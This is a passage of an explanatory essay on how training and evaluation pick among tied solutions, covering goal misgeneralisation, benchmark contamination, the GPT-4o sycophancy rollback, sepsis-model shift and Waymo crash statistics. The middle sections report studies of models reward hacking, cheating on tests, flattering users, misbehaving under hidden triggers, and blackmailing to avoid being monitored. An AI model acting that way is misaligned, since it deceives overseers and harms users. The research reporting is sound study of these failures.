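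A reference model can also make the same mistakes as the system it grades. In the clinical experiment, GPT-5.6 Terra graded the notes and GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the proxy's instructions. If the two models misjudge notes in similar ways, the grades would be too favourable. Dandapanthula and colleagues used a model because they couldn't get physicians to review thousands of notes, but physicians could have checked a random hundred or so to see how often their grades matched the model's.

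Finally, these experiments test only a fairly weak optimiser. They sample 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts, or about a million in total. If the original model gave a disastrous answer once in a million times and the proxy scored it very highly, that answer would appear about once in the whole experiment and hardly affect the average. Reinforcement learning could make the same answer common. The catastrophe theorem of Marklund and colleagues concerns agents that can reliably reach such outcomes, so a good result for best-of-8,192 is weak evidence about those agents.

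## Experiments on which solution training returns

Two solutions can have the same score, and even the same value of the true objective, but behave differently on inputs outside the distribution. Which one training returns then depends on other parts of the procedure, such as the starting weights, the order of the data or the wording of a prompt.

### Two weights that must sum to 1

Suppose a model multiplies two features by weights w₁ and w₂ and adds the results. In the training data, both features always equal 1 and the correct output is always 1. The squared error is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)², so any two weights that sum to 1 give zero error. The pairs (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and (100, −99) are all sample maximisers.

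Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. The error depends only on w₁ + w₂, so each step changes both weights by the same amount and w₁ − w₂ stays constant. With small enough steps, starting from (0, 0) leads to (0.5, 0.5), and starting from (1, −1) leads to (1.5, −0.5). For a new input with features (1, 0), the first model outputs 0.5 and the second outputs 1.5.

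If the two features are always equal, more data won't distinguish between the solutions, because they tie on the true objective as well as on the estimate.

Of all the exact solutions, (0.5, 0.5) is the closest to the origin. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) proves more generally that if a least-squares problem has more weights than examples, and no example is a combination of the others, gradient descent from zero converges to the exact solution closest to the origin. *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias in Deep* (2024) explains that this happens because every step is a combination of the training inputs, so the weights never move in a direction that the data don't cover. Researchers call such a preference an implicit bias because it comes from the training procedure, not the objective.

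The bias depends on details that may seem unimportant. If the steps for w₁ were three times as large as those for w₂, gradient descent from zero would return (0.75, 0.25). If the first feature were recorded in units that doubled its value, it would supply 80% of the output instead of half. *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017) found that in a harder problem, where the solution is a matrix, the starting point and the step size both affect which zero-error solution gradient descent reaches.

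### Models that differ only in their random seed

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many solutions that do about equally well on held-out data. One example is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D for which people stay infectious. Early in an epidemic, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts can be used to estimate only this difference. D = 2 with β = 0.7 and D = 20 with β = 0.25 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, but the share of the population infected at once peaks at 4.5% in the first case and 48% in the second. The researchers' forecast depended on the value of D from which they started the fitting.

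They then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same photographs with the same settings. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. They tested the copies on ordinary photographs and on heavily altered versions of them.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 copies |
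|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

If the accuracies on pixelated images are roughly normal, the best copy is about 11 points more accurate than the worst. Sampling error can't explain this gap, since with 50,000 test images it would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.2 points. Accuracy on the ordinary images also barely predicted which copies would do well on the altered ones.

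The same thing happens in linear models. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so a model can use one in place of another, as with the two weights above. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models that predict eye pressure, using different choices among such variants. The models were about equally accurate for British patients like those in the training data, but their accuracy varied far more for other patients. The rank correlation between a model's accuracy in the first group and its accuracy in the second was only 0.135.

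In a language experiment, 100 versions of the model BERT judged how similar two sentences were, and their accuracy scores ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90. The versions differed more in how closely their associations of occupations with men or women matched the real share of women in each occupation, with correlations ranging from 0.3 to 0.7. The medical imaging results are weaker evidence because they come from ten models each, and some of the differences could be noise.

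D'Amour and colleagues distinguish these ties from another common failure. Doctors sometimes draw ink marks around suspicious moles, and a skin cancer classifier can learn to look for the ink. The ink improves accuracy on the training distribution, so making the classifier ignore it would lower its score. When solutions tie, a developer who knows which behaviour they want can choose it with little or no loss in score.

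### Agents that pursue the wrong goal

In reinforcement learning, policies that earn the same training reward can pursue different goals. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it starts on the left and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so getting the coin and going to the right-hand end earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles.

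This is called goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its abilities but uses them for a different goal. Training broke the tie the same way with every random seed, whereas with ResNet-50 the seed determined how each copy would handle altered images. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

Sometimes neither way of breaking the tie is clearly wrong. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. In a third game, the agent used keys to open chests and earned reward only for opening them. Keys were scarce during training, so collecting every key was a good policy. When keys were plentiful, the agent still collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed its reward.

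A competent agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than one that has stopped working. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, it learned to follow an expert partner. It got stuck when the researchers turned its view upside down. But when they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that partner and kept collecting penalties, even though it could see its own reward.

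Shah and colleagues also found an example that involved no reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, ten example dialogues in which the computer asked the user for the values of two unknown letters before working out an arithmetic expression. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied by asking what 6 was. The examples were consistent both with asking only when a value is unknown and with always asking something before answering.

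### Seeds and training history in newer models

Developers train most large models in several stages, so a goal from one stage might survive into the next. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with 108 small maze agents. Each learned to reach one coloured shape, and most then learned to reach a second one. Brown and Young then had every agent choose between the two objects in each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, which included some colours and shapes that the agents had never seen.

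A single score for each object, calculated separately for each agent, predicted which of two objects the agent would reach more often, with about 90% accuracy on pairs left out of the calculation. Agents kept some preference for features of their first goal after 3 million steps of training on the second. When the two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences a lot. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of the result in the yellow gem experiment, so it would have been wrong to conclude from that experiment that networks generally prefer colour.

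Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) looked for ties in language models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They took billion-weight models pretrained on 25 data sets with three seeds each, and gave each one the same safety training with two further seeds, which produced 150 models. They then measured how often each model refused each of about 3,200 harmful requests that people had disguised to get past safety training.

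Two models from the same pretraining run refused nearly the same requests, with a correlation of 0.984. For models pretrained on the same data with different seeds, the correlation fell to 0.811, and using different data as well lowered it only to 0.779. The seed doesn't fully determine the result, either. When the researchers repeated one pretraining run with its original seed on their own hardware, the new model was barely more similar to the original than a model with a different seed was. Tiny differences in how graphics chips round and add numbers were enough to produce a different model.

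The *overall* refusal rate depended more on the data, which explained about 49% of the variation, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the safety training seed. These shares are uncertain, and the interval for the data's share runs from 12% to 70%. An average can therefore be fairly reproducible while the individual failures behind it change from run to run.

It isn't clear how far this extends to the largest models. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the word predictions of models trained with different seeds. The predictions drifted apart partway through training. They slowly came together again in the larger models, but never in the smaller ones. Very large models may also agree more closely on which requests to refuse, but the models in the refusal experiment had at most a billion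 weights.

### The same reward with different instructions

Language models usually train with a prompt that contains instructions, and developers can change these instructions without changing the reward. They may want to do this when the reward has a loophole. A model that writes code, for example, can often pass the tests by cheating, such as by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected answers, which is called reward hacking. In some experiments, models that learned to do this also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to code.

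Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained the 7-billion-weight Qwen-2 to imitate cheating solutions, which worked only on the test shown, using prompts that asked for such solutions. When later prompted without that instruction, the model cheated less than one trained on the same solutions with an ordinary prompt. With two of the four instructions tried, the trained model also solved more problems correctly than it had before training. A plausible explanation is that when the prompt already asks for cheating, learning to imitate the solutions requires less change to the model's default behaviour.

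Small changes in wording mattered. In a test of whether models agree with users' mistakes, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked, but telling it to "respond" that way worked much less well.

These models learned by imitation, with no reward. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems. They made the tests incorrect, so an honest solution would fail and only cheating earned the reward. All the prompts hinted at how to cheat, and in one condition they also said that cheating was acceptable in this setting. Afterwards, they measured misbehaviour in unrelated situations, including one where the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system to monitor it, and another where it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules.

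| Training | Runs | Misbehaviour outside training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating, ordinary prompt | 5 | 0.25 to 0.36 |
| Cheating, prompt says it is acceptable | 5 | Close to models that never learned to cheat |
| Cheating, after reading documents that say it is acceptable | 4 | 0.37 to 0.55 |

For the last condition, the researchers first trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as a useful way to find flaws in tests. When questioned, the model agreed with the documents. It still misbehaved more than any of the models that had cheated with the ordinary prompt, so a developer who had only asked for its opinion of cheating would have predicted the wrong result.

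Strictly speaking, changing the prompt changes f, because f is an average over inputs, which include the prompt. But all three conditions used the same rule for giving reward, and the best way to earn it was also the same.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) had less success with a similar experiment at the UK AI Security Institute, reported in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, in which the instruction to cheat led to the highest average misbehaviour. Most of the rates were low and the error bars were wide, and Golechha and colleagues agree that it is hard to conclude much. *Countdown-Code* (2026) had a much clearer result with two smaller Qwen models, which cheated nearly 100% of the time with the training instruction and almost never without it.

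The behaviour doesn't disappear, though. In a different paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code with a prompt that described the model as malicious. The models behaved well under ordinary prompts, but telling them they were evil easily brought the bad behaviour back, and sometimes just mentioning writing code did too.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that such triggers can be harmless in themselves. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful answers. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to standard questions were misaligned, but this rose to 25% when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembled the training data. In models trained with an instruction that excused bad behaviour, prompts similar in form to that instruction could trigger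 bad behaviour even if they meant the opposite. Training on the model's own answers reduced this effect but didn't eliminate it.

Part of the benefit may therefore have little to do with what the instruction means. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* argues that any fixed prompt can teach a model to behave one way with the prompt and another way without it. This effect can't explain all of the benefit, because Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions, such as a ban on writing in C#, worked much worse.

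Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, measured how the prompt used in training affects where a learned behaviour appears. They taught two models four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins, under 15 different prompts, producing 120 trained models. A behaviour learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely to other prompts. The more a prompt changed the model's internal activity from its default state, the more the behaviour stayed confined to that prompt (the correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B). In a reinforcement learning test, they added a penalty for departing from a reference persona. This cut reward hacking from between 42% and 55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tried, and the model still became more accurate.

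According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Anthropic used instructions that excuse reward hacking when training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, but these instructions give only partial protection in reinforcement learning.

### Does a trained policy seek reward?

People often describe reinforcement learning as producing an agent that wants reward. Alex Turner disputed this in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. In the simplest policy gradient method, after the policy takes action a in situation x and receives reward R, the update is

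θ ← θ + η · R · ∇ log π(a|x),

where η is a step size and the last factor is the direction that makes the action more likely. R only sets the size of the change. The policy doesn't need to know that R exists, and whatever led it to choose the action gets stronger. In CoinRun, an agent that likes running right and an agent that wants reward would take the same actions and earn the same R.

Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. Turner argues that training is unlikely to produce such an agent, partly because an agent early in training has no concept of reward, so seeking reward can't be among the tendencies that training strengthens.

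The goal misgeneralisation experiments support this. The CoinRun agent ignored the coin, the only thing that had ever earned it a reward, and the sphere agent kept following its partner even though it could observe its score falling. Jose and Stastny's work is also consistent with this, since the same reward rule produced models that behaved very differently in other settings.

One reply is that the argument covers too few algorithms. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection from the writer Gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. A program that looks several moves ahead and picks the move with the highest predicted reward does aim at reward when it acts. A note added to Turner's essay in 2023 limits its argument to model-free policy gradient methods, which don't plan this way. *Two notions of a goal* adds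 that what training optimises is easy to separate from what the agent pursues only if training stops before the agent goes into use, because in an agent that keeps learning both processes run at once.

A stronger reply is that language models are trained on text about rewards and graders before that stage, so seeking reward can be one of the tendencies that reinforcement learning strengthens. Turner has since accepted this point but still predicts that ordinary training won't turn a model into a reward optimiser.

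In the most direct test, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on invented documents that made opposite claims (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other's, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership prefers finishing the task. The researchers then gave both a programming task that the copies could finish only by breaking a promise.

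The experiments used versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In an earlier version, the copy taught by documents that the grader rewarded finishing the task broke its promise 40% of the time, and the other copy 24%. In a late version the figures were 87% and 9%, so the effect of the documents grew from 16 percentage points to 78 as reinforcement learning continued. Similarly, training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's supposed preferences from 33 points to 86.

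A model that cared only about finishing the task would have ignored the documents. The second copy usually gave up the task when it believed that the grader would reward honesty, which comes close to Turner's definition. But the experiment doesn't establish whether the model values reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, and Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking. The model also had no chance to tamper with the reward itself. Turner's point that reward doesn't necessarily become the goal still holds, but the prediction that it won't looks weaker than it did in 2022, at least for models without safety training.

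### What a guarantee about f covers when solutions tie

If two solutions have the same true objective value, any guarantee about f that holds for one holds for the other. A guarantee may also fail to distinguish solutions whose values are close. For example, if the coin is away from the right-hand end in 2% of levels and the reward is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, an agent that always runs right loses at most 0.02 on average. The earlier guarantee, for a million solutions and 10,000 examples, was that the result would be within 0.06 of the best, which doesn't rule out this agent.

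*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that this is a general weakness of nearly maximising an average, whenever the cases that separate the two goals are rare enough. It proposes minimising the largest regret instead, where regret is the best reward available in a level minus the reward the agent gets, and proves that nearly minimising it is robust to this kind of failure. An agent that runs past the coin has a regret of 1 in any level where it does so, however rare such levels are. In experiments, current methods based on the idea misgeneralised less often than ordinary training, but sometimes still did. These methods also need a way to generate levels with the coin in other places, so someone has to anticipate that variation.

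A held-out safety test avoids part of the problem, because it doesn't depend on how training chose the solution. The result applies only to that solution, so a model retrained on the same data needs a new test. The test can also miss a rare trigger. If one conversation in 1,000 contained the Python cue and the model misbehaved in a quarter of those, 5,000 test conversations would contain no misbehaviour about 29% of the time. A developer who suspects a particular trigger can test it separately, using only prompts that contain it.

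A trained model's output on inputs that nobody has sampled can be predicted only from knowledge of the training procedure. For a model with two weights, that knowledge is complete, and anyone can calculate that gradient descent from zero will produce a model that outputs 0.5 when the second feature is missing. Brown and Young can partly predict the preferences of small maze agents from their training history. No comparable theory exists for large language models, and changing the hardware alone can change which requests a model refuses.

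## Measurements on fresh data and on systems in use

Anyone can check a finished solution by scoring it again on new data. The new examples did not influence which solution training returned, so the new score is free of the optimizer's curse. It is usually lower than the old one, and the difference can have several causes.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, wrote the difference as a sum. Let f be a classifier's true accuracy under the original distribution and f′ its true accuracy under the distribution that the new data come from. Then

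old score − new score = (old score − f) + (f − f′) + (f′ − new score).

The first bracket grows when people use the old test set to choose between classifiers. The second comes from a change in the distribution. The third is sampling error in the new test set, which for 10,000 examples is at most about one percentage point either way at 95% confidence.

### A second test set for ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs on which researchers had compared image classifiers for almost ten years, mostly using the same 50,000 test images. Recht and colleagues gathered 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, the original source, and hired crowd workers to check the labels under the original instructions. Every classifier was less accurate on the new photographs, most by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best one's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. They also built a new test set of 2,000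 images for CIFAR-10, on which accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points.

Newer classifiers lost slightly less accuracy on the new ImageNet test than older ones did. AlexNet, from 2012, lost 12.5 points, and the best classifier lost 10.7. This is evidence against overuse of the old test images as the cause. Newer classifiers came after more years of tuning on those images, so overuse should have made them lose the most. The ranking hardly changed, and each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison would miss a loss that was the same for every classifier.

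A change in the distribution was the better explanation, and they tested it by building three versions of the new set. All three contain only correctly labelled photographs from the same source, but differ in how readily the crowd workers accepted the labels.

| How the researchers chose the photographs | Workers who accepted the label | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test set | 73% | −11.8 points |
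| At least 70% acceptance | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Highest acceptance | 93% | +2.1 points |

The first version was supposed to be as easy as the original, and *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains why it was harder. Only about ten workers had judged each photograph, so a confusing photograph could get a high acceptance rate by luck. This was more likely to happen with photographs from Flickr, because ImageNet's makers had already thrown out the confusing ones from their set. Flickr photographs were therefore harder, on average, than ImageNet photographs with the same measured rate.

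Engstrom and colleagues showed each photograph to 40 new workers, who accepted 85.2% of the original labels and 80.7% of the new ones. After correcting for this bias, only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained, give or take 1.5. Overuse of the old images, or any other difference between the two sets, may account for part of that remainder.

### How much a leaderboard gives away

If a million classifiers exist before anyone sees the test set, 50,000 images are enough to estimate the accuracy of all of them to within 1.3 points. But researchers see how earlier models scored before they design the next one. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) explains that reusing a test set is risky because of this feedback.

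Suppose a test has 3,600 yes-or-no questions and someone submits 1,800 sets of random answers. The best set would score about 53%. They could instead reverse the answers in every set that scored below half, then take a majority vote of all 1,800 sets on each question. That vote would score about 71%, but its accuracy on new questions would still be 50%.

Real contestants don't seem to do much of this. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, studied a photo-quality contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. Kaggle shows contestants their scores on a public part of the test set and keeps a private part for the final ranking. This contest had 3,600 public examples and about 1,800 submissions, as in the example above. Yet the top 50 submissions generally did slightly *worse* on the public part than on the private part, apparently because the public part happened to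 contain more hard photographs. (Blum and Hardt picked the 50 by private score, which tilts the comparison a little in that direction.)

In 2019, Roelofs and colleagues made the same comparison for a range of Kaggle contests. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports that public scores predicted the private ranking very well, even in contests with thousands of teams. According to *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), the researchers attributed the cases of poor generalisation more to changes in the data distribution than to overuse of the test data.

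Recht and colleagues suggest two reasons why reusing a test set does so little harm. People may keep a change only when it clearly improves the score. Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm enforces a similar rule by withholding any new score that isn't a clear improvement on the last. Or the classifiers people train may be so alike that the effective number of candidates is small. The ImageNet experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

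Neither reason offers much reassurance when the test set is very small. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) recounts that by 2024 the organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest in abstract puzzles, had reported around 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks. By Hoeffding's inequality, one score on 100 tasks has a margin of about 14 points. The margin for 10,000 solutions at once is 25 points, even if no solution was influenced by earlier scores.

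### Benchmarks for language models

Developers train language models on text from the web, which may include the test questions and their answers. If it does, a test set that was meant to be held out is partly training data, a problem known as contamination.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) tested for this with GSM1k, a new set of problems in the style of the public test GSM8k. The largest drops in accuracy from GSM8k to GSM1k were:

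| Model | GSM8k | GSM1k | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 points |
| math-shepherd-mistral-7b-rl | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 points |
| command | 44.7% | 38.3% | 6.5 points |

If the new problems were just harder, models of similar ability should have dropped by similar amounts. A model that drops much further than its peers has probably trained on the old problems or on close copies of them. But some models rank high on the size of their drop partly by chance, so the smaller drops in the full table may not mean much. Gemma-7b, for example, lost 4.3 points, about 2.2 standard errors, and among dozens of models one or two would show a gap that large by chance. (The paper describes its significance tests as two-tailed, but the p-values in the table are one-tailed, and so half as large.) Yi-6B-Chat's drop is over four standard errors, so chance is a poor explanation for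 it.

Leaderboards based on live votes avoid leaked answers because the questions are new. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings. But developers could enter several private variants and publish only the one with the highest rating. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) tested the effect of this by entering two identical copies of a model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the site. The copies received different ratings, so publishing only the higher one would have been an advantage. Two slightly different versions of a larger model ended up with nine other models between them on the leaderboard.

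A rating in that experiment had a margin of about 20 points either way, which suggests a standard deviation of about 10. The higher-rated of two identical copies would then be overrated by about 6 points on average, and the highest-rated of ten by about 15. When the variants differ in quality, some of the gain is real. One could measure how much by discarding the votes used to choose the winner and collecting new ones for it.

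### An update that users liked

Testing a model on fresh data does not help if the test measures the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes such a case. In late April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

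The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so training on their ratings can favour agreement.

Before the release, OpenAI tried the new model on a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of users who had the old version. Those who tried the new model seemed to like it, and its results on the standard tests also looked good. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but none of the tests that could have delayed the release measured flattery, and OpenAI went ahead.

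The user trial was a reasonable measurement on fresh data, and its result was correct as far as anyone can tell. But it measured approval, including the same kind of thumbs-up ratings that had been used in training. When a proxy reward and a test share a bias, adding more users to the test does not reveal it. In the terms used earlier, the trial had a small estimation gap but a large specification gap. An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the mistake to relying too much on short-term feedback, and a trial of a few days would have the same problem.

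### A sepsis model at other hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. The company Epic built a model into its patient-record software to warn staff which patients are at risk. The usual measure of such a model is the AUROC, the probability that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher risk score than a random patient without it. Assigning scores at random would give an AUROC of 0.5.

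Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from studies at three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three outside studies, covering 922,754 cases, and got 0.65. Sampling error explains almost none of the large variation in results between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports outside estimates from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

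Hospitals can differ in which patients they treat, how common sepsis is among those patients, and what they count as sepsis. *Transforming sepsis management* notes that all of these affect measured performance. Such differences are called distribution shift, and some kinds are easier to deal with than others.

Suppose a sepsis model is right for 90% of surgical patients and 70% of cancer patients. A hospital where 80% of patients are surgical and 20% have cancer would measure an accuracy of 86%, and one with those proportions reversed would measure 74%. If nothing else differs, the second hospital can predict its own figure from the first one's data by reweighting the two groups. But if it also defines sepsis differently, some of the first one's labels are wrong under its definition, so reweighting won't help and the second hospital has to label its own cases.

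When sepsis becomes more or less common, a sepsis model's usefulness can change a great deal while its AUROC stays the same. Suppose a model flags 80% of patients with sepsis and 15% of the others. If 2% of 10,000 patients have sepsis, it flags 160 who have it and 1,470 who don't, so about one alert in ten is correct. If 6% have sepsis, about one in four is correct.

Epic released a second version in November 2022. The first used the same coefficients at every hospital, whereas each hospital trains the second on its own records, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* followed 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92. This is much better than the first version, though most of its many alerts were still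 false. Local training is a sensible response to distribution shift, but Epic also changed the type of model and the definition of sepsis, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from local training.

### Failures too rare to count

Counting failures is a poor way to estimate the rate of very rare ones. If a system fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of approximately −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 0.3%, and the only way to lower it is to run more trials.

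Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied this to driverless cars for the research organisation RAND. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013 and 32,719 people died in crashes, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no deadlier takes

3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. To estimate such a rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, and therefore 8.8 billion miles.

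Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is almost the RAND figure, but the mileage does not by itself show that the cars have passed.

A calculation that requires zero deaths can't be applied to Waymo, whose cars have been in two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. The first was in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding Tesla hit a stopped Waymo, according to the website Humanoid Liability. NBC Bay Area called it the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park, was thrown into the path of another car and died, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*. Two fatal crashes in that distance give a 95% upper bound on the fatal crash rate of about 2.3 per 100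 million miles, twice the human rate of 1.09. Getting the bound below the human rate would take about 578 million miles in total, with no more deaths.

RAND's rate of 1.09 includes every death, whoever caused it, so both deaths belong in the comparison even though neither seems to have been the Waymo's fault. Counting only deaths that the driverless car caused would mean comparing them with only those that human drivers caused. If that halved the human rate, the required distance would double to 550 million miles. Waymo itself accepts that it hasn't driven far enough to draw statistical conclusions about deaths.

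For injuries, which are much more common, the record is already convincing. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. The human figure includes an upward adjustment for crashes not reported to the police, and without it the reduction would be about 74%. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, where human drivers would have had 58. An estimate based on so few crashes is uncertain, but even its 95% upper bound of 7.75 would be 87% below the human figure.

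These are Waymo's own calculations from public crash reports. The independent Insurance Institute for Highway Safety used data from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers over about 50 million miles. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco.

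The RAND calculation also assumes one fixed system, but Waymo kept changing its software. Waymo drove more than half of its 271.3 million miles in the nine months after September 2025, when its total was 127 million. Pooling the miles gives an average rate across versions, weighted by how far each one drove. If a new release had driven 10 million miles without a death, the upper bound from its own record would be 30 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 27 times the human rate. Waymo approves each release using simulations and other tests before it goes on the road, and uses crash statistics as a check afterwards.

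Waymo's cars also moved onto roads that its comparison did not cover. The comparison is limited to surface streets, because Waymo had driven few miles on freeways. In November 2026 California barred its cars from freeways after repeated incidents in construction zones, and Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo also recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Hundreds of millions of miles in city traffic had provided little evidence about closed freeway lanes, and an injury count leaves out cases where a car enters a closed lane but nobody is hurt.

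### When using a solution changes the data

So far the distribution has changed for outside reasons, but a solution can also change it, as policies do in reinforcement learning. A patient whom a sepsis model flags, for example, may get antibiotics. Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this performative prediction in 2020. The true objective becomes

f(θ) = average score of θ over the distribution P(θ),

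where P(θ) is the distribution that results from using θ. Data from before the launch come from a different distribution, so even a large held-out test set can give the wrong answer.

Suppose a hospital that usually has 20 cases of sepsis a week starts forecasting them and assigns extra nurses in proportion to the forecast. The nurses prevent one case for every two forecast, so a forecast of θ leads to 20 − θ/2 cases. The first forecast, from the old records, is 20, and 10 cases occur. The hospital retrains the model on the new figure and forecasts 10, and 15 cases occur. The next forecasts are 15 and 12.5, and they eventually settle at about 13.3, which matches the number of cases that occur. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles in this way when the model's effect on the data is weak enough. If the nurses prevented more than one case for each case forecast, the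 forecasts would swing further apart each time.

The correct forecast is worse for patients than the first one was. The forecast of 20 cases was too high by 10, but because of it the ward had enough nurses to keep the number of cases down to 10. An algorithm that maximises accuracy would still select the correct forecast, because its objective doesn't include what happens to patients.

The same effect distorts measurements of a model in use. In the example with 200 sepsis patients out of 10,000, the model raised 1,630 alerts, of which 160 were correct. If prompt treatment stops 60 of those 160 patients from ever meeting the definition of sepsis, the records will show only 100 correct alerts and 140 cases in total. The share of alerts that are correct falls from 9.8% to 6.1%, and the share of cases caught falls from 80% to 71%. The model therefore looks worse when staff respond better, and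 retraining it on these records would teach it not to flag patients like the 60 whose sepsis was prevented.

### Finding the cause

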